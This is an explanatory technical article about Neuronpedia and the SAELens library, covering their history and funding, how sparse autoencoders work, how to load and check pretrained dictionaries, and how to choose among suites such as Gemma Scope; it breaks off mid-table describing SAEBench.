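# Neuronpedia and SAELens: how pretrained sparse autoencoders are shared, loaded and labelled

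## What Neuronpedia and SAELens are

Neuronpedia is a public website and database for studying the internals of AI language models. SAELens is a free Python library for training, loading and analysing sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that break a model's internal numbers down into parts a person may be able to interpret. Both are used in interpretability, research into how a model gets from its input to its output. A researcher can load an SAE with SAELens and look up its parts on Neuronpedia, where each has a page with example texts and usually a short label written by another language model. Researchers who work this way depend on other people's decisions about which SAEs are easy to obtain, and on labels that may never have been checked.

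### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. This running total is called the residual stream. The numbers the model computes for a token at any point are called the token's activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the residual stream holds 2,304 numbers per token.

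Reading these numbers one at a time rarely works. Google's PAIR research group explains in an introduction for lay readers that a single position in the list may respond to many different things. This is called polysemanticity. According to the superposition hypothesis, it happens because models often need to represent more features of their input than they have neurons, so several features must share the same numbers.

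An SAE tries to separate them. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation vector x and computes

`z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)`

and its second half, the decoder, rebuilds an approximation of the original vector:

`x_hat = W_dec z + b_dec`

Training determines the two matrices W and the two vectors b. The function f makes many entries of z exactly zero; the simplest choice, ReLU, does this to every negative number. Each entry of z belongs to one latent, which Neuronpedia's pages call a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's direction. The full set of directions is called the dictionary, though "dictionary" can also mean one trained SAE. The number of latents is the SAE's width.

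Suppose each activation x has only two numbers, and a dictionary of width four has learned the directions below. The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction, subtracts 0.1 and applies ReLU. On the first token, latent 1 gets 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0 − 0.1 = 1.9.

| Latent | Direction | Responds to | Token A, x = (2, −1) | Token B, x = (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | legal language | 1.9 | 0 |
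| 2 | (0, 1) | French | 0 | 2.9 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | sport | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | dates | 0.9 | 0 |

Token A might come from the date line of a contract. The decoder computes 1.9 × (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0, −1) = (1.9, −0.9), which is close to the original (2, −1). Two latents are active on token A and one on token B, so L0, the average number of active latents per token, is 1.5. The first number in x is polysemantic because it is positive for legal language and negative for sport. Two numbers can represent four topics only because few topics occur at once. On a token equally about law and sport, the two contributions would cancel.

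Training minimises the squared distance between x and x_hat while limiting the number or strength of the active latents, often with a penalty. A heavier penalty gives a lower L0 and a less accurate reconstruction. Nothing in this objective requires a latent to have a meaning. The topics in the table were assigned for the example, but in a real dictionary nobody knows in advance what latent 3 responds to, or whether it responds to anything a person would recognise.

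Each SAE is also trained on activations from one place in one model, called its hook point. The residual stream after layer 12 is one hook point, and the output of a layer's attention step is another. Neuronpedia's SAE names include the model and the hook point. The site's documentation page *Sparse Autoencoder* gives the example GPT2-SMALL@9-RES-JB, which stands for GPT-2 small, layer 9, residual stream, trained by Joseph Bloom.

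### The problem before 2024

By early 2024 many groups were training SAEs. *Announcing Neuronpedia* (2024), the launch post by Johnny Lin and Joseph Bloom, described SAEs and their data as being "in different places in wildly different formats". To use someone else's SAE, a researcher had to work out which activations it took as input, find its files and write code to read them.

Even then the researcher had only matrices. To see what a latent responds to, someone has to run the model over a lot of text, record where the latent is active, and display the strongest examples. The AI company Anthropic had published such displays, called feature dashboards, for its own SAEs, and Callum McDougall had reproduced the design in an open tool, SAE Vis. But the work grows with the number of latents. Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards, had about 294,000 latents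 across twelve layers. Lin and Bloom reported that producing and storing dashboards was difficult even at this scale.

### Neuronpedia, from neurons to SAEs and back

Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the individual neurons of GPT-2 small, and SAEs came later (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). Lin built it using data and code from OpenAI's Superalignment team and from Neuroscope, an earlier neuron browser by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. Before working on interpretability, he was an engineer at Apple and founded a privacy startup.

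Lin's first experiment was a game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop, in which players looked at texts that activated a neuron and explained what the texts had in common. He counts over 10,000 explanations from users, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. (In an earlier progress note he gave a figure of about 20,000, without stating whether players wrote them all.) The scores came from OpenAI's method, in which a language model uses the explanation to predict the neuron's activity on texts already known to activate it strongly. An explanation that outscored GPT-4's therefore predicted the neuron's activity better on those texts, but may not have described the neuron better in general.

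The project was small, and Lin sought donations for it on a Manifund page titled *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*. The first grant was $2,500 from Austin Chen, who admired the website but had little idea whether it would be useful for AI safety. Another commenter asked why people should name neurons at all when a network could do it. Lin answered that the machine explanations "aren't great", and conceded that the site would probably have to move beyond single neurons. By 9 February 2024 the money had run out, and he was paying the bills himself, doing all the coding and working more than 70 hours a week. He was asking for $250,000 to cover a year. He said the site held only GPT-2 small because that model could more or less run on ordinary processors, while the larger GPT2-XL needed expensive graphics chips.

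Bloom, who had just published his GPT-2 SAEs, prompted the change of direction. Lin put all of them on the site, dropped the game and announced the new Neuronpedia in March 2024, with a year of funding from the Long Term Future Fund, a grant-maker concerned with risks from advanced technology. Visitors could open a dashboard for each latent, type in their own text to see whether the latent activated, and search some 300,000 latents at once for ones that responded to a given sentence. They could also collect latents in lists and comment on them. Lin and Bloom considered testing latents on live text essential because "maximum activating examples can be misleading". GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the labels, which Lin and Bloom called "not currently amazing".

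The team then moved on to larger models. It planned 40 million dashboards with automatic labels for Gemma Scope, the suite of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. It had finished about a fifth of them when it applied for compute funding in the Manifund proposal *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*. Nanda, who had suggested the application, expected to fund at least part of it.

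On 31 March 2025 Lin released the site's code so others could run private copies with their own models or contribute changes to the public site. The accompanying data, more than four terabytes, covered 11 models, over 60 million latents and similar items, over 50 million explanations and over 3 billion recorded activations.

By late November 2026, Neuronpedia's home page listed more than 40 models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and over five terabytes of data. It also offered a search across 50 million latents. The total number of latents is probably much higher, since Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, put Gemma Scope 2 alone, DeepMind's follow-up suite for Gemma 3, at more than 64 million.

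SAEs are now one method among several on the site. Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, the opening page of its documentation, lists these other tools:

- steering, which changes a model's output by adding a latent's direction or another vector to its activations;
- circuit tracing, which draws a graph of the steps behind a particular output;
- a browser for more than 36,000 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in 37 models;
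- the Jacobian lens, which shows concepts a model has in play at each token;
- natural language autoencoders, which translate activations directly into sentences.

*The Residual Stream*, Neuronpedia's blog index, lists seven posts from January to October 2026, and none of their titles leads with a new set of SAEs. The November 2026 post was about neurons, the site's starting point, with 8.6 million of them and 1.3 million community explanations. The site still adds SAEs, including some for Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, but they are no longer its main focus as they were in 2024.

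### SAELens, from one researcher's code to a shared library

SAELens grew out of the code Bloom used to train his own SAEs. He wrote it during MATS, an AI safety research training programme, where Nanda was his mentor. A copy in Lin's GitHub account still has the earlier name, mats_sae_training.

The first packaged version, 0.1.0, appeared on 6 April 2024, according to the release list in piwheels' *sae-lens*. Versions 1.0.0, 2.0.0 and 3.0.0 followed by 28 May. By a common convention, a new first digit means that existing code may stop working, so early users had to work with software that changed every few weeks. The pace then slowed, and version 6.0.0, which changed both training and loading, came out on 14 July 2025. Because of these changes, anyone repeating an older experiment has to know which version it used.

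By mid-2024, Bloom and David Chanin maintained the library together, according to *SAE Lens*, the PyPI page for version 3.9.2. Chanin was its active developer by January 2026, and in its July 2026 post *Jacobian Lens*, Neuronpedia thanked several outside contributors for a surge of new work. The code is in Decode Research's GitHub account, where about 1,000 users had bookmarked it by late 2025 and 196 had made their own copies.

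According to Decode Research's documentation, *SAELens*, the library is meant for training SAEs, analysing them together with the networks they come from, and producing insights that make it easier to build safe AI. In practice it also solves much of the format problem of 2024. A single command with two short names fetches a published SAE and prepares it for use, and programmers can write converters for SAEs from other libraries. The loaded SAE accepts activations from any model that runs in PyTorch, the standard toolkit for neural networks, as long as the vectors have the right length.

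### Who runs and funds them

Lin, Bloom and Curt Tigges formed Decode Research, the organisation behind both projects. In 2025 Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing* credited Lin as Neuronpedia lead and Tigges as science lead and director. Bloom has since moved to the UK government's AI Security Institute, where he runs a team that looks for signs of deception inside models. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* named Neuronpedia LLC as the operator in April 2025, while the donation page *Decode* presents Neuronpedia and SAELens as one project under Ashgro Inc.

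For users, Neuronpedia and SAELens are effectively one project, and an SAE added to one can easily be added to the other. Chanin and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the two "are the same organization" and that the Neuronpedia website uses the SAELens library heavily. When Neuronpedia added a batch of Qwen and Olmo SAEs in May 2026, Chanin added support for them to SAELens.

Neuronpedia's home page lists Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund among the site's supporters, and Lin has also thanked the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Most of these are philanthropic funders concerned with AI safety, but Anthropic also supplies research that the site features, including the Jacobian lens and the natural language autoencoders. The site therefore has ties to laboratories whose work it displays, though this does not show that money bought prominence.

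### The model from biology, and the founders' doubts

Lin and Bloom took their idea of a shared resource from the life sciences, where researchers pool data on genomes and proteins in shared databases. Bloom had studied computational biology and worked with biopharmaceutical companies as a data scientist. The founders hoped that neural network researchers would likewise share results, curate one another's findings and run experiments on common material.

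The comparison fits the engineering better than the objects being catalogued. A latent belongs to a particular dictionary, whereas a gene is in the organism regardless of who sequences it. Another SAE trained on the same activations, with a different width or penalty, may divide them up differently. An entry on Neuronpedia therefore describes the model through one dictionary, and how well that dictionary represents the model has to be assessed separately.

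The founders raised this question in their launch post, under the entry "what if SAEs suck?" They replied that they were "cautiously optimistic" and that the science was far from settled. They hoped the platform would help the field find out quickly if SAEs turned out badly, by testing them against other techniques and letting people try to break them. They also expected some of their own tools to prove useless. Bloom later wrote in an online comment that "we're still confused about SAE features a lot of the time".

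This attitude led to two benchmarks. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, including Lin, Tigges, Bloom and Chanin, 2024) introduced a suite of eight evaluations, with results for more than 200 SAEs on Neuronpedia. In April 2026 SAELens added SynthSAEBench, which *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes as a set of 16,000 artificial features. Because its makers put the features there, they can check whether an SAE finds them, whereas no one has a list of the correct features for a real language model.

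Lin and Chanin (2026), from the team, wrote in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that automatic labelling involves many "vibes-based" settings, such as the prompt's wording and the choice of data to show the labelling model.

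## Loading a dictionary by name

SAELens loads a dictionary with `SAE.from_pretrained`, which takes a release and an `sae_id`. The release is a group of dictionaries published together, and the `sae_id` identifies one of them. For example, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope suite includes a dictionary of width 16,384 for the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Its release is `gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical` and its `sae_id` is `layer_12/width_16k/canonical`.

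The command is easy to use, but a successful load doesn't show that the SAE is receiving the right input. This SAE will process any vector of 2,304 numbers, whether it comes from layer 12, layer 13 or a random number generator, as in the first encoding example in SAELens' *Usage Guide*. Researchers therefore need to know what the command does and how to check the result.

### From two names to a working SAE

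SAELens first looks up the names in its registry, `pretrained_saes.yaml`, a text file that comes with the library. The registry gives the location of the files on Hugging Face, a website where people share models and data, along with the model's name and often the matching Neuronpedia ID. The location can be more specific than the short name, because DeepMind released several dictionaries with different L0s for each layer and width, and "canonical" stands for one of them. For example, Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-9b · 7-gemmascope-res-131k*, a layer 7 dictionary of the larger Gemma 2 9B, shows the path `google/gemma-scope-9b-pt-res/layer_7/width_131k/average_l0_119`, which ends with the dictionary's L0. If a name is not in the registry and does not match a Hugging Face repository, the command stops with an error.

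SAELens then downloads the files. In the library's own format, these are a settings file, a weights file and sometimes a file of sparsity statistics. In *sae_lens_final*, a repository by BayesianMonster, the three files are 2.3 kB, 151 MB and 98.4 kB respectively. At four bytes per number, the statistics file has room for about 24,600 numbers, probably one per latent.

Other publishers arrange their files differently, so SAELens needs a loader to convert them. On Hugging Face, the user dhruvbpai pointed out in *SAE Incorrect Fields* that the printed summary of one SAE showed an encoder but no decoder. The summary left out the decoder because it was a separate matrix. The encoder was a standard PyTorch layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 outputs. Such a layer stores its matrix with one row per output, but SAELens keeps one row per input, so a loader has to transpose the matrix as well as rename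 it. SAELens' own older files also need conversion. In September 2025, version 6.12.3 fixed how the library converted old TopK SAEs, according to SAELens' *Releases* (2025).

The settings also determine which architecture class SAELens uses, that is, which code turns the encoder's output into latents. Since version 6 each architecture has had its own class. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which compares a_i, latent i's entry in `W_enc x + b_enc`, with that latent's own threshold θ_i:

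`z_i = a_i if a_i > θ_i, otherwise 0`

With a threshold of 3, a latent with an encoder output of 2.5 stays off, and one with an output of 3.5 keeps the full 3.5. A TopK SAE instead keeps a fixed number of the largest outputs. The choice of class matters because the same matrices produce different latent values under different rules. With a plain ReLU, every Gemma Scope latent whose output is between zero and its threshold would wrongly switch on.

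Finally, SAELens attaches metadata, including the model's name, the hook point and the length of the text passages used. The matrices contain no reference to a model, so the user relies on the metadata to connect them to the right activations.

### One dictionary, several names

The same dictionary and its hook point have different names in different tools:

| Where | Name |
|---|---|
| SAELens | `gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical`, `layer_12/width_16k/canonical` |
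| Neuronpedia | `gemma-2-2b`, `12-gemmascope-res-16k` |
| Hook point in TransformerLens | `blocks.12.hook_resid_post` |
| Hook point in Hugging Face Transformers | output of `layers[12]` |

TransformerLens is a library for inspecting language models, and SAELens takes its hook names from it. Transformers is the standard library for running models from Hugging Face.

The word "release" also has two meanings. Neuronpedia uses it for everything that accompanies a paper, which may cover several kinds of hook point. It uses "SAE set" for a group of SAEs across layers that share the same method and kind of hook point. A SAELens release is often closer to a Neuronpedia SAE set.

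SAELens IDs don't follow one pattern either. For the dictionaries in *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, the ID is the hook point, such as `blocks.5.hook_resid_post`, while an ID from Google's *Gemma Scope 2* looks like `layer_17_width_16k_l0_medium`. Copying names from SAELens' current list is safer than copying them from a publisher's page, because the two can differ. For example, the *Gemma Scope 2* model card gives a release name ending in `-resid_post`, but the corresponding name in SAELens' guide ends in `-res`.

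### Dictionaries outside the registry

SAELens can also load a dictionary that is not in the registry. If someone trained it with SAELens and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the repository's name can serve as the release and the folder path as the ID. Hugging Face lists such repositories under the tag `saelens`. *SAEs for use with the SAELens library*, by seonglae, describes one with the release name `seonglae/gemma-2-2b-sae`, which holds six SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Their IDs include the hook point, the width (18,432), the number of latents allowed per token (64) and the training text. Anyone can share a dictionary this way without asking the library's maintainers, but there is no guarantee that anyone else has tested it.

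For files in another format, a programmer can write a custom loader and pass it to the same command. SAELens' developers ask people who write a good one to contribute it to the library. The contributor copies the code repository, adds the loader or registry entry, runs the automatic checks and submits the change for review. Any new code should also come with tests, according to SAELens' *Contributing*. Adding a new kind of SAE takes more work, because the programmer has to write a configuration class and a class for the network, then register both, as SAELens' *Creating Custom SAE Architectures* explains.

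Getting these entries right involves a lot of detail. SAELens added its fuller set of Gemma Scope entries in version 3.14.0, released on 5 August 2024. The changelog, in a copy kept by the security company Safety, lists an improved Gemma 2 loader, corrected file paths, a switch to Google's own repository and a clearer error message for wrong IDs. In October 2025 contributors added Temporal SAEs, a newer architecture. According to SAELens' release notes, they also corrected a layer index and a hook name, and compared the new code's output with the original implementation's. This comparison can expose a conversion that runs without errors but gives the wrong numbers.

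### Loading and running the layer 12 dictionary

The encoder and decoder of the layer 12 dictionary each hold 2,304 × 16,384 = 37,748,736 numbers. Together they hold about 75.5 million, which take up 302 MB at 32 bits per number. The biases and thresholds add only about 35,000 numbers. Storing everything at 16 bits would halve the size. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found in *Gemma Scope* that running both the model and the SAEs at 16 bits made a negligible difference to reconstruction.

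The following code loads the model and the dictionary, runs a short prompt and finds the ten most active latents on its last token:

```python
from sae_lens import SAE, HookedSAETransformer

lm = HookedSAETransformer.from_pretrained_no_processing(
    "gemma-2-2b", device="cpu")
dictionary = SAE.from_pretrained(
    "gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical",   # release
    "layer_12/width_16k/canonical",      # sae_id
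    device="cpu")

hook = dictionary.cfg.metadata.hook_name
_, cache = lm.run_with_cache("The lease ends on 4 May", names_filter=hook)
z = dictionary.encode(cache[hook])[0]
values, ids = z[-1].topk(10)
```

`z` is a table with one row per token and 16,384 columns, one per latent. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists an L0 of 80.47, so a typical row should have about 80 active latents, or half a percent of the total. `ids` contains the numbers of the strongest latents, each of which has a page on Neuronpedia. `values` contains how active they are, but neither list shows what the latents mean.

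### Loads that succeed and still give wrong numbers

Most SAEs were trained on a model's raw activations, but TransformerLens alters some models by default when it loads them. One change centres the weights that write to the residual stream, so that the numbers in each activation vector average zero. GPT-2 subtracts this average anyway before a layer uses the vector, so centring changes the SAE's output without affecting the model's predictions. In the toy dictionary of width four, token B had the activation (0, 3), and only the French latent was active, at 2.9. Centring turns (0, 3) into (−1.5, 1.5), which lowers the French latent to 1.4 and activates the sport latent, also at 1.4. To avoid this, SAELens' developers recommend loading the model with `from_pretrained_no_processing`, as in the code above. For people who train their own dictionaries, SAELens' *Training SAEs* similarly recommends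 turning off the setting `center_writing_weights`.

Many models are designed to receive a special marker before the first word, and activations at that position can be enormous. Lieberum and colleagues left start markers, end markers and padding out of the training data for Gemma Scope, so its dictionaries never learned to reconstruct them. The model should still receive the start marker, but the user should discard the first row of `z` before computing averages or searching for strong latents. Whether to add a marker depends on how the publisher trained the dictionary. Since SAELens version 6, this setting, `prepend_bos`, has been in the metadata rather than the main configuration. SAELens' own example notebooks read it from the wrong place until version 6.14.1.

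Chat models add to the problem. When Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, they also left out the fixed text before a user's message, because its activations were much larger than the rest.

Activations also differ in scale, and publishers handle this differently. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues divided the activations at each hook point by a constant c, chosen so that their mean squared length was 1, and built the constant into the weights after training. Multiplying `b_enc`, `b_dec` and the thresholds by c lets an SAE trained on x/c accept x directly. The encoder's output, the latents and the reconstruction become c times as large, and the same latents stay active. A user who reads about the scaling and repeats it would get wrong results. At layer 12, where the activations have an average length of 149 according to Neuronpedia, the input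 would be roughly 149 times too small.

By contrast, users of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries must centre and normalise each token's activation. The right procedure depends on the publisher, and a loader has to preserve it. In July 2024 SAELens became able to read scaling factors from the registry and build them into the weights, according to the changelog in Safety's copy.

A researcher who moves between libraries can misinterpret a hook name and take the wrong vector. Layer numbers start at zero, so layer 12 is the thirteenth layer. Transformers can return a list of the model's hidden states, but the list begins with the token embeddings, so its entry 12 is the output of layer 11. In TransformerLens, `hook_resid_pre` at layer 8 is the same vector as `hook_resid_post` at layer 7. The residual stream has the same length everywhere in a model, so PyTorch doesn't raise an error if the researcher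 uses the wrong layer. Mistakes are also possible with the layers' other outputs. Lieberum and colleagues read the output of Gemma 2's MLP, a part of each layer that processes every token separately, after a normalisation step. The vector just before that step has the same length but different values. Some SAELens dictionaries include the Hugging Face name in `cfg.metadata.hf_hook_name`, so the researcher doesn't have to work it out.

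Using the wrong version of the model may do less harm. Lieberum and colleagues inserted dictionaries trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B into the chat version. This degraded the model's predictions only slightly more than inserting dictionaries trained on the chat version. The reconstruction of the activations looked somewhat worse, so the result does not show that the two sets of dictionaries are interchangeable for every purpose.

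The published information is sometimes wrong. According to the changelog kept by Safety, SAELens' maintainers once corrected the width of the Llama Scope "32x" dictionaries, which is 131,072, or 32 times the model's input size of 4,096. An incorrect width will probably be noticed because the matrices have a different shape, but an incorrect layer number can go unnoticed. Other descriptions are merely confusing. On the page for its 4B chat model, Google describes the residual-stream dictionaries as trained on the 270M base model, apparently a leftover from another page. Neuronpedia lists a public version of the Pile, a large text collection, as the dataset for the layer 12 dictionary, but Lieberum and colleagues trained it on different text, similar to the training data of the first Gemma models.

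A smaller problem is that many online examples predate version 6 of SAELens, which changed what `SAE.from_pretrained` returns in July 2025. The command used to return the SAE, a dictionary of settings and, where available, sparsity statistics. It now returns only the SAE. The settings were included to help users debug older configurations, according to SAELens' earlier documentation. Code written for three values should still work but produces a warning, according to SAELens' migration guide, and a separate command provides the old behaviour. Google's model card for Gemma Scope 2 still used the three-value form in August 2026. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* adds `[0]` to select the first value, a form the migration guide does not mention.

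### Checking the reconstruction

The simplest check is to print the metadata and compare the model, hook point, input size and width with the publisher's description. This takes seconds but cannot detect a wrong scale or an altered model. To detect those, the user has to run the dictionary on ordinary text and compare the results with published figures.

One such figure is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

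`explained variance = 1 − mean(‖x − x_hat‖²) / mean(‖x − x_mean‖²)`

Here x_mean is the average activation. The fraction on the right is also called the fraction of variance unexplained. In the toy dictionary, the two tokens had activations (2, −1) and (0, 3), and the SAE rebuilt them as (1.9, −0.9) and (0, 2.9). The squared errors are 0.02 and 0.01. The average activation is (1, 1), and each token's squared distance from it is 5. Explained variance is therefore 1 − 0.03/10 = 0.997.

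For the layer 12 dictionary, Neuronpedia gives a much lower value, 0.75. Small differences in the formula can change this value. Neuronpedia's mean squared error of 1.54 per number adds up to about 3,550 for a whole vector, which is 16% of the squared average length. Someone who forgot to subtract the average activation would therefore get roughly 0.84 and might conclude that the dictionary was better than Neuronpedia reports.

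Published values exist for many other dictionaries. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* lists one for every layer, including 0.726 for the standard version at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* gives 99.15% at layer 0 and 98.37% at layer 1. A user whose result is far from the published one has reason to check for a loading error before concluding that the dictionary is faulty.

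However, a high explained variance can be misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, November 2026) showed that a few huge activations can put almost all the variance along a single direction. An SAE that reproduces this direction gets a high score even if it does badly on everything else. Delisle and Tan's own dictionaries for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of what lay outside the main direction. Leaving out the first position reduced the main direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen the share stayed at 99.7%.

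The problem affects published suites unevenly. Delisle and Tan divided the unexplained share of variance outside the main direction by the overall unexplained share. The ratio was typically between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, so its explained variance is not inflated in this way. For Gemma Scope 2 the ratio was 2.1. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries it was 10.9 when they measured the error on the original activations and 1.03 when they used normalised ones. A comparison with a published value is therefore fair only if both measurements use the same tokens and the same scaling.

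Another check looks at the model's predictions. The user replaces the activations at the hook point with the SAE's reconstruction, lets the model continue and measures its cross-entropy loss. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Neuronpedia reports three values for the layer 12 dictionary:

| Activations at layer 12 | Cross-entropy loss |
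|---|---|
| Original | 2.94 |
| Replaced by the SAE's reconstruction | 3.05 |
| Removed (ablation) | 12.44 |

The cross-entropy score places the middle value on a scale from 0, as bad as removing the activations, to 1, as good as the original:

`score = (12.44 − 3.05) / (12.44 − 2.94) = 9.39 / 9.50 = 0.99`

The score looks almost perfect partly because the baseline is so weak. Its loss of 12.44 is about what a model would get by guessing at random among Gemma's 256,000 tokens. A dictionary that raised the loss to 3.89 would still score 0.90, although the model would typically give the correct token only about 40% of its original probability. The increase in loss is more informative, and Lieberum and colleagues used it as their main measure of reconstruction. Here it is 0.11, which corresponds to a drop of about 10% in the probability of the correct token.

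Neuronpedia computed its reconstruction figures on 409,600 tokens, so a single sentence will not reproduce them exactly, but a few hundred passages of ordinary text should come close. The test works only if the SAELens option `use_error_term` is off. When it is on, the library adds the reconstruction error back to the SAE's output, which restores the original activation. The loss then equals that of the untouched model, and the score is 1 however bad the dictionary is.

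These averages can look normal even if the latents are misnumbered, because reordering the encoder and decoder together doesn't change the reconstruction. To check the numbering, the user can enter a sentence on Neuronpedia's page for one latent and compare the activations there with the corresponding entry of `z`. If the latent is active on the same tokens with nearly the same values, the label on that page belongs to the latent in the user's copy.

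## Choosing a dictionary, and how the catalogue shaped what was studied

A researcher can replace the layer 12 dictionary with any of several thousand others by changing two names. They differ in model, layer, width, L0, architecture and site (the part of the layer whose output the SAE reads). Some come in separate versions for base and chat models. But many combinations don't exist, and the documentation and demos point users towards a few that do.

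### The main suites

| Suite | Models | Dictionaries | Widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs (2024) | GPT-2 small | 12, one per layer | 24,576 |
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, parts of 27B and 9B chat | over 2,000 | 16,384 to 1 million |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | 256 | 32,768 and 131,072 |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3 from 270M to 27B, base and chat | at least four per layer and site | 16,384 to 1 million |

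Bloom chose GPT-2 small because interpretability researchers had already studied it extensively, and the residual stream because it contains the sum of the earlier layers' outputs. According to *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, a dictionary took about three hours to train. L0 rises from 12 at layer 0 to 71 at layer 9, partly because Bloom used the same sparsity penalty throughout. Activations are larger in later layers, and the reconstruction error grows faster with their size than the penalty does, so the penalty has less influence there. Comparing an early layer with a late one therefore also means comparing two levels of sparsity.

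Gemma Scope has over 400 dictionaries, or over 2,000 counting versions with different L0s, but its coverage is uneven. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. But they made a full series of widths only for the residual stream at layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model. The 27B model and the chat version of the 9B model have dictionaries at only three layers each.

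Gemma Scope 2 fills many of these gaps. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes dictionaries for every layer of ten models, the base and chat versions of five sizes. Each layer and site has dictionaries of two widths, 16k and 262k, with two L0 targets per width. Four layers per model have a larger selection. The dictionary names contain "small" (10–20), "medium" (30–60) or "big" (90–150) instead of exact L0s.

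Newer models had fewer dictionaries until 2026. By October of that year, Neuronpedia had Chanin's dictionaries for Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, Adam Karvonen's for Qwen 3, and Qwen Scope from Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models.

### Matching the dictionary to the task

The model has to be able to do whatever the researcher wants to study. Karvonen and colleagues tried to test whether SAEs could remove dangerous biology knowledge from Gemma 2 2B, but only one of the available question sets allowed a meaningful test, because the model did too poorly on the others. A small model does take much less memory and computing power to run. Gemma 2 2B has 2.6 billion parameters, which take up about 5 GB at 16 bits each, so it fits on an ordinary graphics card.

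The best layer depends on the use. Steering needs enough later layers for the change to affect the output. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas of the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B chat model, excluded layer 29 because steering there barely changed the text. For classification, the raw activations can help identify a good layer. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested SAEs as inputs to probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Probes on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B worked best at layer 20, so the researchers used SAEs from that layer.

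Google DeepMind recommends residual-stream SAEs for steering and for finding latents connected to a behaviour. It recommends transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input, for tracing circuits. However, Lieberum and colleagues found that inserting the reconstructions of residual-stream SAEs harmed the model's predictions more than inserting those of attention or MLP SAEs. They think this is because all later layers depend on the residual stream, whereas a single layer's output is only a small part of it.

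A wider dictionary usually gives a better reconstruction at the same L0, but some of its extra latents are variants of ones a narrower dictionary already has. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports an experiment with two Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with widths of 16,384 and 32,768. The researchers added latents from the wider dictionary to the narrower one and measured the change in reconstruction error. They also measured each added latent's cosine similarity to the closest latent already there (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). Latents with a similarity below 0.4 tended to reduce the error because they carried information the narrower dictionary lacked, while more similar latents tended to increase it because they duplicated what was there. A concept that has one latent at one width may therefore have several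 at another.

Wider dictionaries also need more memory. The encoder and decoder of a million-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 2B contain 4.8 billion numbers, more than the model does, and take up 19 GB at 32 bits. The 16,384-latent version takes up 0.3 GB.

There is less agreement about L0. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise between tasks. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), by Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, instead puts the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at about 200 to 250. They argue that an SAE with too few active latents mixes together features that often occur together. In the toy dictionary from earlier, token A combined legal language and a date, with the activation (2, −1). If only one latent could be active, a latent for that mixture, pointing along (2, −1), would reconstruct the token better than a latent for law or dates alone.

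The right L0 also depends on what the user wants to do. According to Karvonen and colleagues, lower L0s often make latents easier for people to interpret, while higher ones improve reconstruction. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, probes seemed to work better with higher L0s, and width hardly mattered.

A user studying a chat model can choose dictionaries trained on that model or on its base version. Dictionaries trained on the base version often work on the chat model too, as Lieberum and colleagues found for Gemma 2. But they may miss what chat training added, which is a reason to use the chat-model dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 when studying refusals or personas.

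### What SAEBench measures

Architectures are hard to compare across suites because the suites also differ in training text, width and L0. Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained seven architectures on the same activations, from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. They used three widths and a range of L0s, and tested the results in eight ways:

| Test | Question |
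|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Does the model still predict text well when it uses the SAE's reconstruction? |
| Automated interpretability | Can a language model use a latent's label to predict which texts activate it? |
| Sparse probing | Can one latent, or a few, identify a known concept such as sentiment? |
| Feature absorption | Does a latent miss cases that its apparent meaning should cover? |
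| RAVEL | Can a change to the latents alter one fact and leave related facts intact? |
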